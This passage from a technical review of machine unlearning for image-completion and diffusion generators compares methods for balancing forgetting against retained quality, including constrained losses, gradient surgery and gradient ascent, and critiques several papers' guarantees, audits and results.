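Forgetting has improved nearly as much as it will once the weight α reaches 0.1 on the VQ-GAN and 0.2 on the masked autoencoder. Larger weights make little difference, and a hundredfold increase raises the retain-set FID by less than 4 on either model. Li and colleagues chose 0.25, but 0.2 or 0.5 would have worked about as well.

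This flat result suggests that the two aims rarely conflict for randomly chosen classes. If the surroundings show which set a picture belongs to, the encoder can satisfy both parts of the loss at once. I expect the weight to matter more for a forget set of ponds and a retain set of lakes.

The same flatness may not hold for the alternatives, which ran with the noise method's settings, including α = 0.25 and the same number of passes. These settings are especially likely to hurt raised loss, because it has no natural stopping point. When Singh, Singh and Arora (2026) used raised loss in *To forget is to preserve* for a very different task, outlining brain tissue in scans, accuracy on retained patients fell from 0.86 after 20 passes to 0.46 after 50. A fairer comparison would tune the weight and the length of training separately for each target.

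## Controlling the trade-off between forgetting and quality

The weight α gives an operator little control over how much a model forgets. In Li and colleagues' tests, values from 0.1 to 1 gave nearly the same results, and an operator can't tell from a value such as 0.25 how much forgetting to expect. A fixed α can also lead training to neglect either forgetting or quality when the two conflict. Later methods either adjust the balance at every training step or let the operator set a limit on one of the losses.

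### Conflicting gradients

Let F(θ) be the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and R(θ) the retain loss, which is low when retained scenes come out well. The gradient ∇F lists how fast F rises as each of the network's weights increases, and ∇R does the same for R. A training step moves the weights a small distance μ against some direction g:

θ ← θ − μ · g

F then falls by about μ(∇F · g), and R by about μ(∇R · g), so the two dot products measure progress on forgetting and retention.

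The forget and retain gradients, ∇F and ∇R, conflict when ∇F · ∇R is negative. An example is a network with two weights, where ∇F = (1, 0) and ∇R = (−1, 2). Lowering the first weight reduces the forget loss but raises the retain loss. Lowering the second reduces the retain loss and doesn't change the forget loss. The sum of the gradients is (0, 2), so a small descent step reduces the retain loss by 4 times the step size and doesn't change the forget loss. If the forget gradient is weighted by α = 0.25, the sum becomes (−0.75, 2), and the step raises the forget loss.

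This may be temporary, because the gradients change as the second weight moves. Training stops permanently only where the weighted sum of the gradients is zero. At such a point, the two gradients have opposite directions, so no small step could improve both losses. Training on a weighted sum can therefore reach a compromise, but the operator has little control over which one.

Minimizing αF + R, where F is the forget loss and R is the retain loss, also cannot select some compromises, whatever the weight α. For example, if only three models are possible, with forget and retain losses of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), the middle model has a lower total than the first only if α is below 2/3, and a lower total than the last only if α is above 3/2. No value of α meets both conditions. An operator who instead asks for the lowest retain loss among models with a forget loss of at most 7 gets the middle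 model.

It is less clear how often the gradients conflict in practice. *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ko, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that they usually do, but the flat scores for α suggest that they usually don't for randomly chosen classes.

### Pareto optimality

Feng and colleagues describe the best available compromises using Pareto optimality, a standard idea from optimization. One model *dominates* another if neither of its losses is higher and at least one is lower. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other model dominates it, and the losses of all such models form the *Pareto front*. The three models above are all Pareto optimal. A fourth with losses of (7, 7) would not be, because the (6, 6) model dominates it.

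A Pareto-optimal model has not necessarily forgotten much. A model meant to forget lighthouses may still draw one every time it is prompted to, yet it is Pareto optimal if any change that lowers its forget loss would raise its retain loss. The operator therefore still has to choose a point on the Pareto front.

### A limit on the forget loss

Feng and colleagues let the operator choose by setting a limit ε:

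minimize R(θ) subject to F(θ) ≤ ε

This ε is unrelated to the noise in the diffusion loss. Forgetting is the constraint because the law may require it, and quality on the retained classes is preserved as far as that constraint allows.

Feng and colleagues define the forget loss F as the distance between the new model's completion of a forgotten scene and the original model's output for a picture of Gaussian noise. R is the distance between the two models' completions of a retained scene. The method compares outputs rather than encodings and trains both the encoder and the decoder. The paper justifies the noise target with the false lemma from 2024, but the constrained procedure would also work with another forget loss.

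At each step, the method picks the direction g closest to the retain gradient that still makes a required amount of progress ψ on forgetting, so that ∇F · g ≥ ψ. The solution is

g = ∇R + η · ∇F, with η = max( (ψ − ∇F · ∇R) / ‖∇F‖², 0 )

In the example above, with ψ = 0.5, η is (0.5 + 1)/1 = 1.5 and the step is

g = (−1, 2) + 1.5 · (1, 0) = (0.5, 2)

Progress is 0.5 on forgetting and 3.5 on retention, so both losses fall. The update direction is still a weighted sum of the gradients, but the method recalculates the weight η at every step.

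Only the progress on forgetting is certain. If the retain gradient were (−1, 0.5), η would again be 1.5 and the step would be (0.5, 0.5). Progress on retention would then be −0.25, so the retain loss would rise.

### The two extremes and the settings between them

An operator can't choose a sensible ε without knowing the range of possible forget losses, so Feng and colleagues first find the two ends of that range.

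For the strongest forgetting, they look for the lowest retain loss among the models with the lowest possible forget loss. They don't know that lowest value beforehand, so they set the required progress to

ψ = a · ‖∇F‖^δ

which stays positive until the forget gradient vanishes. Of the four exponents they tried, δ = 2 gave the best overall speed. Whenever η is positive, this choice amounts to removing the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, and then adding a times the forget gradient. The example above corresponds to a = 0.5. For the diffusion model they used a = 1.

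They mistakenly write that a larger exponent δ speeds up convergence on the forget loss. By their formula, the remaining error after t steps shrinks like 1/t^(1/δ), which is slower for larger δ.

For the weakest forgetting, the two losses swap roles. The forget losses of the two resulting models set the range from which the operator picks ε. The required progress is now proportional to F − ε, so it is positive when the forget loss is above the limit and negative when it is below. A negative value lets the model undo some forgetting. With ψ = −0.3, the step in the example becomes (−0.3, 2). The forget loss rises slightly, and progress on retention increases from 3.5 to 4.3.

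### Results for the diffusion model

Feng and colleagues tested the two extremes and three settings evenly spaced between them. For the diffusion model, with the larger hole, the scores were:

| Setting | Forget-set FID | Retain-set FID | Forget-set CLIP | Retain-set CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.1 | 81.5 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Strongest forgetting | 165.1 | 95.4 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| ε 25% of the way up | 138.0 | 84.2 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
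| ε 50% of the way up | 118.8 | 71.4 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| ε 75% of the way up | 104.2 | 63.6 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Weakest forgetting | 90.0 | 53.0 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

The control works in that each looser limit gives less forgetting and a better retain-set FID. The strongest setting also beats the paper's re-run of the noise method on all four measures. Its advantage is narrow on the retain set (95.4 against 98.8 for FID, and 0.81 against 0.80 for CLIP similarity) and larger on the forget set, with an FID of 165.1 against 149.2. The paper reports a single score for each setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

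The same change in ε affects different models very differently. On the masked autoencoder, moving a quarter of the way from the strongest setting to the weakest lowers the forget-set FID from 154.6 to 85.4, which undoes more than half of the adjustable forgetting. The FID at the weakest setting is 31.3. On the VQ-GAN, moving through the whole range barely changes the content of forgotten scenes. Their CLIP similarity rises from 0.46 to 0.48, compared with 0.78 for the original model, while the retain-set FID improves from 26.4 to 20.3. An operator of that VQ-GAN could reasonably choose the weakest setting, since it reduces forgetting very little.

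### A retain-set FID better than the original's

Three of the five settings have a lower retain-set FID than the original diffusion model, and the weakest setting lowers it from 81.5 to 53.0. This is odd because the retain loss measures distance from the original model's own completions. A model that matched those completions on retained scenes would also have an FID of about 81.5, so the completions must have changed considerably.

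However, CLIP similarity to the real photographs fell from 0.91 to 0.84. As a group, the completions looked more like photographs of the retained classes, but each one resembled its own photograph less. I think the most likely explanation is the extra training on those classes, though the scores don't establish it. A model that has just seen 250,000 photographs from fifty kinds of scene may fill in a kitchen with a typical counter, whereas the original model would have followed the particular kitchen more closely. For this to happen, the training would have to pull the model toward the real photographs as well as toward the original's outputs, as the ordinary diffusion loss does. The VQ-GAN and the masked autoencoder show no such improvement in their completions as a group at any setting.

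FID is biased when computed from small samples, and the bias differs between generators and is probably large here. It may also contribute to the drop to 53.0, so the drop is weak evidence that unlearning improved the model.

These scores also cannot be compared with those of Li and colleagues, because the two papers used different test photographs and probably different numbers of them. The constrained method's forget-set FID of 165.1 is higher than the 107.9 reported for the 2024 noise method, which would suggest more forgetting. However, the noise method started from a much lower FID and rose by more, 93 compared with 83, which would suggest the opposite.

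### How much the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues prove that their solutions are Pareto optimal if, among other conditions, both losses are convex near the solution, meaning that each is shaped like a single bowl there. Neural network losses generally have many valleys, and even where the condition holds, convexity near a solution doesn't rule out better models farther away.

Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and both losses follow the same curve, with a local minimum of 1 at θ = 0 and a lower minimum of 0 at θ = 5. Near θ = 0 the losses are convex, and at θ = 0 both gradients vanish. With a limit of ε = 2, the method stops there if it starts nearby. The model at θ = 5 is better on both losses, so the solution is not Pareto optimal. Local convexity can support at most a comparison with nearby models.

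In their appendix, Feng and colleagues concede that without convexity the solutions may be only weakly Pareto optimal (no other model is better on both losses) or Pareto stable (roughly, no small step improves both). Any point where the gradient of a plain weighted sum is zero is also Pareto stable. The theory therefore gives little reason to prefer the constrained method over a weighted sum. The constrained method's advantage is that the operator can set a limit.

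The guarantee also covers only the losses, not image quality. Three of the five settings achieve a better FID than the original model, even though no model can achieve a lower retain loss.

### Moving to where the gradients agree

Patel and Qiu, in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, keep the sum of the two losses but evaluate the forget loss at a different point. They take a small trial step on the retain loss,

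θ′ = θ − a · ∇R(θ)

and minimize R(θ) + F(θ′). When a is small,

F(θ′) ≈ F(θ) − a · ∇F(θ) · ∇R(θ)

so the objective now includes a reward for gradients that point the same way. In the two-weight example the dot product is −1, and with a = 0.01 the conflict adds 0.01 to the objective. Over many steps this should steer the network toward weights where the conflict is smaller. It does not guarantee progress on either loss at any one step.

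In tests on image classifiers, a = 0.01 brought the unlearned model closest to a retrained one. Larger values made training unstable, and much smaller ones reduced the method to the plain sum. Patel and Qiu measured the angle between the two gradients in one layer of a classifier during unlearning and found that the gradients conflicted less than with the plain sum.

Patel and Qiu then removed one class at a time from a CIFAR-10 diffusion model. Their method, SalUn and the retrained model all had an unlearning accuracy of 100%. FID on the retained classes, where lower is better, was 9.76 for their method, 11.25 for SalUn and 11.69 for the retrained model. Judged by image quality alone, their method did best. Judged by closeness to the retrained model, the standard Patel and Qiu use for their classifiers, SalUn did better.

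With Stable Diffusion on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the gradient-alignment method had a reported average FID of 0.98, against 1.22 for SalUn. Each method had the lower FID on five classes. Most of the difference in the averages comes from one class, tench (a fish), and without it the averages are 1.00 and 1.08. So the evidence that aligning the gradients helps a generator is weak.

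### Steps that improve both losses

Ko and colleagues change the step itself whenever the gradients conflict. They remove from each gradient the part that works against the other, and add what is left:

g = [ ∇F − (∇F · ∇R / ‖∇R‖²) · ∇R ] + [ ∇R − (∇F · ∇R / ‖∇F‖²) · ∇F ]

In the example, the first bracket is (0.8, 0.4) and the second is (0, 2), which gives a step of (0.8, 2.4).

| Rule | Step | Progress on forgetting | Progress on retention |
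|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α = 0.25 | (−0.75, 2) | −0.75 | 4.75 |
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues, ψ = 0.5 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Ko and colleagues | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4 |

The last step is about a fifth longer than the one above it, which explains some of its extra progress. Unlike the constrained rule, if the step is small enough, it lowers both losses whenever the gradients conflict but are not exact opposites. It has no setting for how much forgetting the operator wants, although the forget loss still has a weight.

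The formula is the same as *gradient surgery*, an earlier method for training one network on several tasks. Ko and colleagues claim to prove that it is also optimal, meaning that it lowers the sum of the losses fastest among directions that raise neither loss. The example contradicts this. The plain sum (0, 2) raises neither loss, and for steps of length 1 it lowers their total by 2 per unit of μ, while the surgery step lowers it by about 1.9. The plain sum is therefore the better direction by their definition, even though it makes no progress on forgetting. The surgery step is useful because it improves both losses, which their definition doesn't require.

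Ko and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, using a forgetting objective that raised the loss up to a cap. Averaged over the ten choices of forgotten class, the plain sum removed the class completely but gave an FID of 14.1. The surgery step lowered the FID to 9.8 and still removed the class completely. Adding their procedure for varying the retain data lowered it to 6.5.

SalUn had an unlearning accuracy of only 51% in Ko and colleagues' tests, compared with 100% in those of Patel and Qiu. Ko and colleagues used just fifty photographs per retained class, and they scored the pictures with a CLIP classifier whose options included "random noise" as well as the real classes. Either difference could matter, so comparing balancing methods across the two papers would be unwise.

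The choice of retain photographs mattered at least as much as the update rule. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues drew the same number of retain photographs either from the two classes most similar to the forgotten one or evenly from all the remaining classes. The broader set cut FID from 156 to 95 for the plain sum and from 131 to 48 for the surgery step. Protecting the most similar classes was not enough to protect the others. The standard Places-365 split may have the same problem because its retain set leaves out 265 classes, although forgetting by raising the loss, as in this experiment, is especially destructive.

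Tests on Stable Diffusion partly support this. After removing nudity, Ko and colleagues scored how well images generated from new, harmless prompts matched those prompts. The original model scored 0.352, the plain sum with varied retain data 0.348, the surgery step without varied data 0.320, and the surgery step with varied data 0.350. The update rule made more difference when they removed Van Gogh's style. With varied data, the plain sum scored 0.333 and the surgery step 0.352.

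### A threshold for each unwanted class

Feng and colleagues put a ceiling on the distance from noise, while Khalafi and colleagues put a floor under the distance from the unwanted pictures. Their approach allows a separate threshold for every class. A single ε covers the whole forget set, so fifty classes could meet it on average while one of them survived almost intact. With separate thresholds, each class i has its own weight λᵢ, and training alternates between updating the network and updating the weights:

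λᵢ ← max( λᵢ + s · (bᵢ − Dᵢ), 0 )

Here bᵢ is the required divergence from class i, Dᵢ is the current divergence and s is a step size. Suppose the required divergence is 3 for both lighthouses and harbors, the current divergences are 1 and 4, and s is 0.1. The weight on lighthouses rises by 0.2 and the weight on harbors falls by 0.1, so training concentrates on the class that is harder to forget.

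Besides the version that subtracts the unwanted distribution u from the original distribution q, Khalafi and colleagues give two others, which require a model of the unwanted content. One reverses the direction of the divergence, and its solution divides a power of q by a power of u. The other limits the average likelihood of the generated pictures under u, and its solution is proportional to q · exp(−λu).

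Division and the exponential version treat retained pictures differently. If two retained pictures are equally likely under q but have likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.001 under u, dividing by the square root of u makes the second about 3.2 times as likely as the first, although the operator wanted neither to change. The exponential version with λ = 10 makes the second only 9% more likely. In a test with three clusters of points, removing one cluster by division pushed the other two away from it, and the exponential version largely avoided this. For scenes, division might make the model forget ponds but also shift its lakes toward ones that look less like ponds.

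Khalafi and colleagues prove that all three versions have *strong duality*, which means that suitable weights λ lead to the same optimum as the thresholds. This is compatible with the example in which no α could select the (6, 6) model, because the theorem allows any distribution over pictures and the example had only three models. Given two generators, one can take the probabilities of the first for some pictures and those of the second for the rest, and divide the pictures so that every loss lands at the desired point in between. These intermediate distributions provide the trade-offs that a weighted sum would otherwise miss. Khalafi and colleagues consider their approach more tractable than nesting one optimization inside another, as EraseDiff does.

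Weights and thresholds give the same result at the optimum, so the reason to prefer thresholds is practical. An operator can explain a required distance more easily than a weight, and tuning fifty weights by hand is infeasible.

The theorem extends to diffusion models only if the network is assumed to be flexible enough, but no real network can produce every distribution. Khalafi and colleagues expect networks to fall well short when the retained and unwanted concepts are closely entangled. Ponds and lakes are entangled in this way, so the theory is least reliable in the cases where the operator most needs help balancing forgetting against quality.

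The experiments also removed targets very different from scene classes. One removed three face photographs from a diffusion model, and at the same level of forgetting the model changed less than when all three photographs had equal weights. Others removed one concept from Stable Diffusion, such as horses from pictures of cowboys, or several concepts at once. Training with the likelihood limit sometimes diverged on Stable Diffusion, and the published comparison includes only the runs that converged, so an operator should expect some attempts to fail.

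## Imitating a model that never saw the classes

The noise method and the constrained method both train a model to return static for forgotten scenes. Varshney and Torra object to that target. Their argument has three premises:

1. Unlearning should produce the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced.
2. A retrained model still applies general patterns, such as the way rocks meet water, to kinds of scene it never saw.
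3. A model that applies such patterns fills the hole in a forgotten scene with something plausible.

A model that returns noise has therefore missed the goal. The second and third premises are hard to dispute for photographs of scenes, because they have so much in common. The first premise is a choice about what unlearning is for, and someone who defends returning noise can reject it.

### The reply from content bans

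An operator who bans a kind of picture wants a generator that can't make it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that retraining without such pictures doesn't ensure this. The paper distinguishes *removal*, which takes the influence of training data out of a model, from *suppression*, which keeps content out of the model's outputs, and argues that neither can replace the other.

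One example is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes personal photographs in which he appears, and the model can still draw something very like him. Even a model that perfectly imitates a retrained one could therefore violate a ban on generating a particular character.

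The reply fits the safety motive that Li and colleagues mention, but their paper opens with the right to be forgotten and users' deletion requests, where the objection is stronger. Even there, the law doesn't always require deletion. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that required Google to hide certain results from searchers in member states, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

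The reply justifies making a model unable to draw a banned class, but it doesn't justify choosing noise as the replacement. A model that always drew a headland in place of a lighthouse would satisfy a ban as well as one that drew noise.

The retrained model also depends on which pictures someone decides to leave out of its training data. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues ask whether those should include pictures of people in Halloween costumes. For lighthouses, the hard case might be a harbor photograph with a lighthouse on the horizon. Feng and colleagues similarly consider exact unlearning suited to specific training images but hard to extend to generators that generalize strongly.

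Varshney and Torra also require outputs on forgotten scenes to differ by at least λ from the original model's, which doesn't follow from their argument. Suppose λ is 10, and retraining would change the outputs by only 4 because most of what was in the hole can be inferred from its surroundings. The retrained model would fail the test, even though it is the model they want to imitate.

### Raising the loss, then fine-tuning

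Their method has two stages:

1. Copy the original model and train the copy on forgotten photographs with the sign of the update reversed, θ ← θ + η∇L(θ), so that the loss L rises. Here θ is the network's weights and η is the learning rate. Stop when the copy is at least λ away from the original, or after a set number of passes.
2. Fine-tune the result on retained photographs for a set number of passes.

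This first stage is called *gradient ascent*. The raised-loss target in Li and colleagues' comparison used the same idea but protected retained scenes at the same time. Here the repair happens in a second stage, which has no forgetting term and so does nothing to stop a forgotten class from coming back.

The first stage, ascent, moves the model away from the retrained model it is supposed to imitate. On CIFAR-10, Varshney and Torra found that the distance between the two models' outputs grew during five passes of ascent and shrank during fine-tuning. Ascent is useful only if it breaks down something that fine-tuning alone would leave in place.

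There are good reasons to doubt that gradient ascent reliably imitates a model that never saw the classes. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested ascent on image classifiers, both alone and with descent steps on the retain set, and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. One of the better results removed 0.2% of the data with about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

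Part of their explanation applies to images chosen at random. If F is the number of removed images, a retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by e or more with probability at most

2 · exp(−2Fe²)

For 1,000 images and a difference of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. A retrained classifier therefore does about as well on the removed images as on any others. Since the retrained classifier is the target, making an unlearned classifier do badly on those images moves it away from the target. The bound doesn't cover the removal of a whole class, because a class is not a random sample. A retrained model should do worse on a class it never saw.

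Another part of the explanation might carry over to classes. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, correlations between the forget and retain sets can put the retrained model and the end point of ascent on opposite sides of the original. If a weight is 2 in the original, 3 after retraining and 1 at the end of ascent with descent, every step moves it further from its retrained value, so stopping early doesn't help. They also construct a small example in which later fine-tuning can't escape the point where ascent left the model. Ponds and lakes are correlated in much this way, although nobody has shown the same effect for scene completion.

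Ascent can also damage a generator quickly. *UNO* reports that when a model of handwritten digits had to forget the digit 1, 49 steps of ascent made it lose the other digits too, and that adding descent on the retained digits did not prevent this.

### What the (ε, δ) guarantee means

Varshney and Torra also claim a formal guarantee, called *(ε, δ)-unlearning*. This ε is a third use of the letter, unrelated to the noise in the diffusion loss or the limit on the forget loss. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, give the standard definition, which borrows from differential privacy. Training and unlearning involve chance, so the same procedure can end in different networks. Let U be the network that comes out of unlearning, and let A be the network from some procedure that never had access to the forget set. For every set O of possible networks,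 the definition requires

Pr[U in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A in O] + δ

and the same with U and A exchanged. Here ε is at least 0, and δ is between 0 and 1.

For example, let O be the set of all networks that would complete one particular photograph with a lighthouse. Suppose 5% of training runs without the forget set end in such a network. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the share of unlearning runs that do so must lie between about 3.6% and 6.5%. If ε and δ are both 0, nobody can distinguish the two procedures by their results. If δ is 1, every unlearning procedure meets the condition.

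The definition does not require good image quality. Discarding the model and returning a blank network satisfies it perfectly, because a procedure without access to the forget set could return the same network.

Varshney and Torra state that T steps of ascent give

ε = 0 and δ = η(T + 1)G²

where G is an upper limit on the length of the gradient. They assume that the loss is convex and that the gradient's length also stays above some positive number. They acknowledge that image-to-image models usually have non-convex losses, and point to other theoretical work that makes the same assumption. The inequality they print for convexity actually describes a concave function, though a correct argument from convexity gives nearly the same bound on the loss.

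The larger problem is that their derivation shows only that the loss after ascent is at most η(T + 1)G² above the original model's loss. It contains no retrained model and no probabilities, so the bound does not establish (ε, δ)-unlearning.

The formula also behaves unlike a guarantee of forgetting:

- It gives the smallest δ, and so the strongest guarantee, when T is 0 and no unlearning has happened.
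- With η = 0.001, G = 1 and 1,000 steps, δ is 1.001, which is not even an allowed value.
- If we multiply the loss by 10 and divide the learning rate by 10, every update stays the same and so does the final model, but δ becomes ten times larger.

### Whether a guarantee can survive fine-tuning

Varshney and Torra say that the guarantee from the first stage still holds after the second. This is sound as a general rule, because if two networks are hard to tell apart, the same further training can't make them easier to tell apart, provided it uses nothing from the forget set. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) relies on the same rule to keep its guarantee through later fine-tuning on retained data.

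It is less clear whether the second stage meets that condition. The printed objective compares the new model's completions of retained photographs with the original model's. The original model learned from the forget set, so its completions could reintroduce some of that information into the new model. The pseudocode appears to use the ordinary training loss instead, which would avoid the problem. Either way, the rule can only preserve an existing guarantee, and the first stage doesn't provide one.

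Fine-tuning can undo whatever rise in loss ascent achieves. The paper acknowledges that this can happen when individual images are removed, since similar photographs in the retain set may teach the model the same patterns again.

A valid guarantee for a neural network requires a different procedure. Koloskova and colleagues first limit the length of the weight vector. They then fine-tune on retained data only, limiting the length of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise to the weights at every step. The noise gradually hides whether the starting network had learned from the forget set. Their proof doesn't require a convex loss. They say that fine-tuning, with or without gradient ascent, provides no such guarantee by itself. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual way to get guarantees for non-convex models.

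### A mark in the forget images

Without a valid guarantee, the case for the method rests on tests. Varshney and Torra propose an audit that doesn't depend on picture quality:

1. Put a visible mark, "+++", at the center of every forget image.
2. Fine-tune the original model on these images, so that it learns to draw the mark. The result is the *marked model*.
3. Apply the unlearning method to the marked model.
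4. Cut the center out of forget images, have the unlearned model fill it in, and look for the mark.

The hole removes the mark from the input, so a mark in the output must come from the weights. The model could learn to fill the hole with plausible scenery from the retained photographs, but not with a row of plus signs, so if the mark reappears, the marked images still influence the model.

Similar audits already existed for other models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes one in which users plant a secret pattern in their own data. After they ask for that data to be deleted, a statistical test checks whether the model still responds to the pattern.

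A missing mark is weaker evidence than a surviving one. The model learned the mark in a short round of fine-tuning just before unlearning, but it learned about lighthouses from thousands of photographs over a long training run. Fine-tuning on unmarked pictures might overwrite the mark and leave the model's knowledge of lighthouses almost untouched. An audit is also no substitute for a guarantee. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses the word "certified" only for closeness to a model that learned from retained data alone, not for passing a particular audit.

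### Comparison with a retrained autoencoder

Only the CIFAR-10 experiments include a retrained model for comparison. In the main one, Varshney and Torra removed one class from a small autoencoder and trained another on the remaining nine. The table gives the FID between each method's outputs and the retrained model's, so lower is better on both sets. "Fine-tuning only" appears to skip the first stage, and "both at once" appears to combine the two objectives.

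| Method | Marked images, forget / retain | Unmarked images, forget / retain |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent only | 237.7 / 210.1 | 209.3 / 175.7 |
| Both at once | 202.1 / 127.7 | 191.2 / 98.7 |
| Noise method | 123.6 / 74.2 | 103.3 / 63.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 46.9 / 3.8 | 12.6 / 3.8 |
| Ascent, then fine-tuning | 16.2 / 6.1 | 12.1 / 4.8 |

The results on marked images support the objection to noise. The noise method's completions of the forgotten class were at a distance of 123.6 from the retrained model's, compared with 16.2 for the two-stage method's. Sample pictures are consistent with these scores, since neither the two-stage model nor the retrained one drew the mark.

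In the unmarked results, fine-tuning alone came within half a point of the full method on the forgotten class and did slightly better on the retained ones. Ascent seems to have helped remove the mark, but it made almost no difference when the class was the only thing to forget.

The paper doesn't report how far the original autoencoder was from the retrained one. If that distance was already about 12, a method could have scored well by changing nothing. The inception scores for marked images are all between 1.05 and 1.13, barely above the minimum of 1. The classifier must have given nearly the same answer for every picture, so these outputs are a poor test of whether a class was removed. The noise method's high FIDs on retained classes may be partly due to settings that didn't suit such a small network.

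Another CIFAR-10 experiment removed only some of the images in two classes. When it removed 20% or 75% of them, every method, including ascent alone, had a forget-set FID of about 110 relative to the retrained model. These scores can't rank the methods, so the only evidence in these cases is a set of sample pictures, in which only the two-stage method removed the mark completely.

### Diffusion outputs close to the original's

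For the diffusion model, Varshney and Torra's reference was the original model before it was fine-tuned on marked images. The dataset was ImageNet according to the caption but Places-365 according to the text. With the larger hole, the two-stage method's completions of forget images had an FID of 14.0 against the original model's and a CLIP similarity of 0.945. The noise method scored 101.8 and 0.498. Varshney and Torra treat the low FID as evidence of effective unlearning because it means the mark is gone.

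The original model never learned the mark, but it could already complete the forgotten classes. Suppose the marked model fills a gap with a lighthouse and three plus signs, and the unlearned model fills it with only a lighthouse. The unlearned model's outputs would have a low FID from the original's, so it would pass the audit even though it still draws lighthouses.

The scores suggest that something like this happened. A method that had removed particular classes should have changed them much more than the others. In a run without marks, the two-stage method's FID from the original was 14.2 on forgotten classes and 9.9 on retained ones. With the smaller hole, the forgotten classes changed less than the retained ones, at 4.7 against 7.3. On the VQ-GAN with the larger hole, the scores were nearly equal, at 14.5 and 14.3.

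A retrained diffusion model might also be this close to the original, since ordinary scenery could account for much of the similarity, but nobody can check this without such a model. If it is true, meeting the retraining standard requires very little change here and wouldn't help an operator who wants the class gone. Running a scene classifier on the completions before and after unlearning would at least show whether fewer of them contained the forgotten class.

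The paper also changes its measure of success between experiments. For the marked VQ-GAN, Varshney and Torra measure forget-set FID against the marked model and count a higher score as better. Their method scored 27.4, compared with 53.6 for the noise method and 109.9 for the raised-loss method. They suggest elsewhere that more ascent steps would move the outputs farther away, but they don't show how much retained quality would be lost.

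### Classes in neither set

The paper's most useful result for the standard Places-365 design comes from 50 randomly chosen untouched classes. Varshney and Torra measured how far each method had moved the diffusion model's completions for these classes from the original model's. The next table shows these scores beside those from the marked run, all for the larger hole. Both sets presumably come from the same models, though the paper doesn't say so.

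| Method | Forget-set FID | Untouched-class FID | Retain-set FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent, then fine-tuning | 14.0 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Raw-noise encodings | 44.3 | 26.2 | 18.8 |
| Raised loss | 89.4 | 49.4 | 114.2 |
| Noise as the picture | 54.6 | 56.5 | 12.6 |
| Noise method | 101.8 | 79.1 | 13.8 |

On retained classes, the noise method looks about as harmless as the two-stage method. On untouched classes, its FID is 79.1, about three-quarters of the way from its retain-set score to its forget-set score. An operator who used it to remove fifty kinds of scene might also lose much of the other 265, and the standard test would not show the loss.

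This is unsurprising given the noise method's loss function, which trains the encoder to separate fifty classes from fifty others and has no term for anything else. The encoder can treat a scene outside both groups like either one, depending on which cues it learned. The average could therefore combine classes that are almost unaffected with classes that now produce noise. Scores for each class would show which ones were damaged and whether they resemble the forgotten ones.

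The damage was smaller on the VQ-GAN, where the noise method scored 26.3 on 50 untouched ImageNet classes and the two-stage method scored 12.4. Raw-noise encodings did about as well, at 12.6.

A wider retain set might prevent much of the damage. Li and colleagues' proxy experiment drew on all 265 untouched classes, and completions of the fifty classes left out of training became only somewhat worse. This suggests that an operator who still has the photographs should sample retained images from every class the model is meant to keep.

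The two-stage method's score of 12.7 is harder to count as a success. An unchanged model would score 0 on this test, and this model changed by about the same small amount on forgotten, untouched and retained classes. The method preserved the model's other knowledge, but it seems to have also preserved the classes it was meant to forget.

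## Generators that are told the class by a label or a prompt

Unlike Palette, most diffusion generators receive the class as an input. Some take a label, such as one of the ten class names in CIFAR-10, and others take a text prompt, such as "a photo of a church". Unlearning can then teach the network a new response to that one input. If f(yₜ, c) is the network's noise estimate for a noisy picture yₜ and class c (leaving out the step number), the forget loss usually has the form

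F(θ) = E ‖ f(yₜ, church) − target ‖²

where yₜ is a noisy picture of a church and the target is the estimate the network should give instead. The target can be random noise, or the network's own estimate for a different class.

Labels remove the conflict over the creek in a forest. If one of two nearly identical photographs is labelled "creek" and the other "forest", the network can produce a different output for each label.

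The drawback is that the network also receives the noisy picture, which can itself show a church. Suppose each picture is a single number, 3 for a church and −3 for any other building, and a tenth of the pictures that the model draws for "building" are churches. Unlearning has trained the network to treat "church" as "building". Early in generation, with γ = 0.01, a church appears as about 0.3 under noise of size 1. The network's best estimate of the chance that it is a church is then 12%, hardly more than the initial 10%. Later, with γ = 0.5, the church appears as about 2.1 under noise of size 0.7, and the network can identify it almost with certainty.

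A user could therefore recover a church under either label by starting from a half-noised photograph of it, which many generators accept. Training with the forget loss also changes little when a church is only lightly noised, because the estimate for "building" that it trains toward already restores the church, so most of the forgetting has to come from the noisier steps.

### Selective Amnesia, SalUn and EraseDiff

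Selective Amnesia (Heng and Soh, 2023) borrows from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network something new without losing what it already knows. Its loss adds three parts:

- the ordinary training error on replacement pictures paired with the forgotten label, so that "church" comes to mean something else;
- the ordinary training error on replayed pictures, which the original model generates for the retained labels before unlearning starts;
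- a penalty on changing important weights, called elastic weight consolidation.

In its standard form, the penalty is

(λ/2) · Σᵢ kᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

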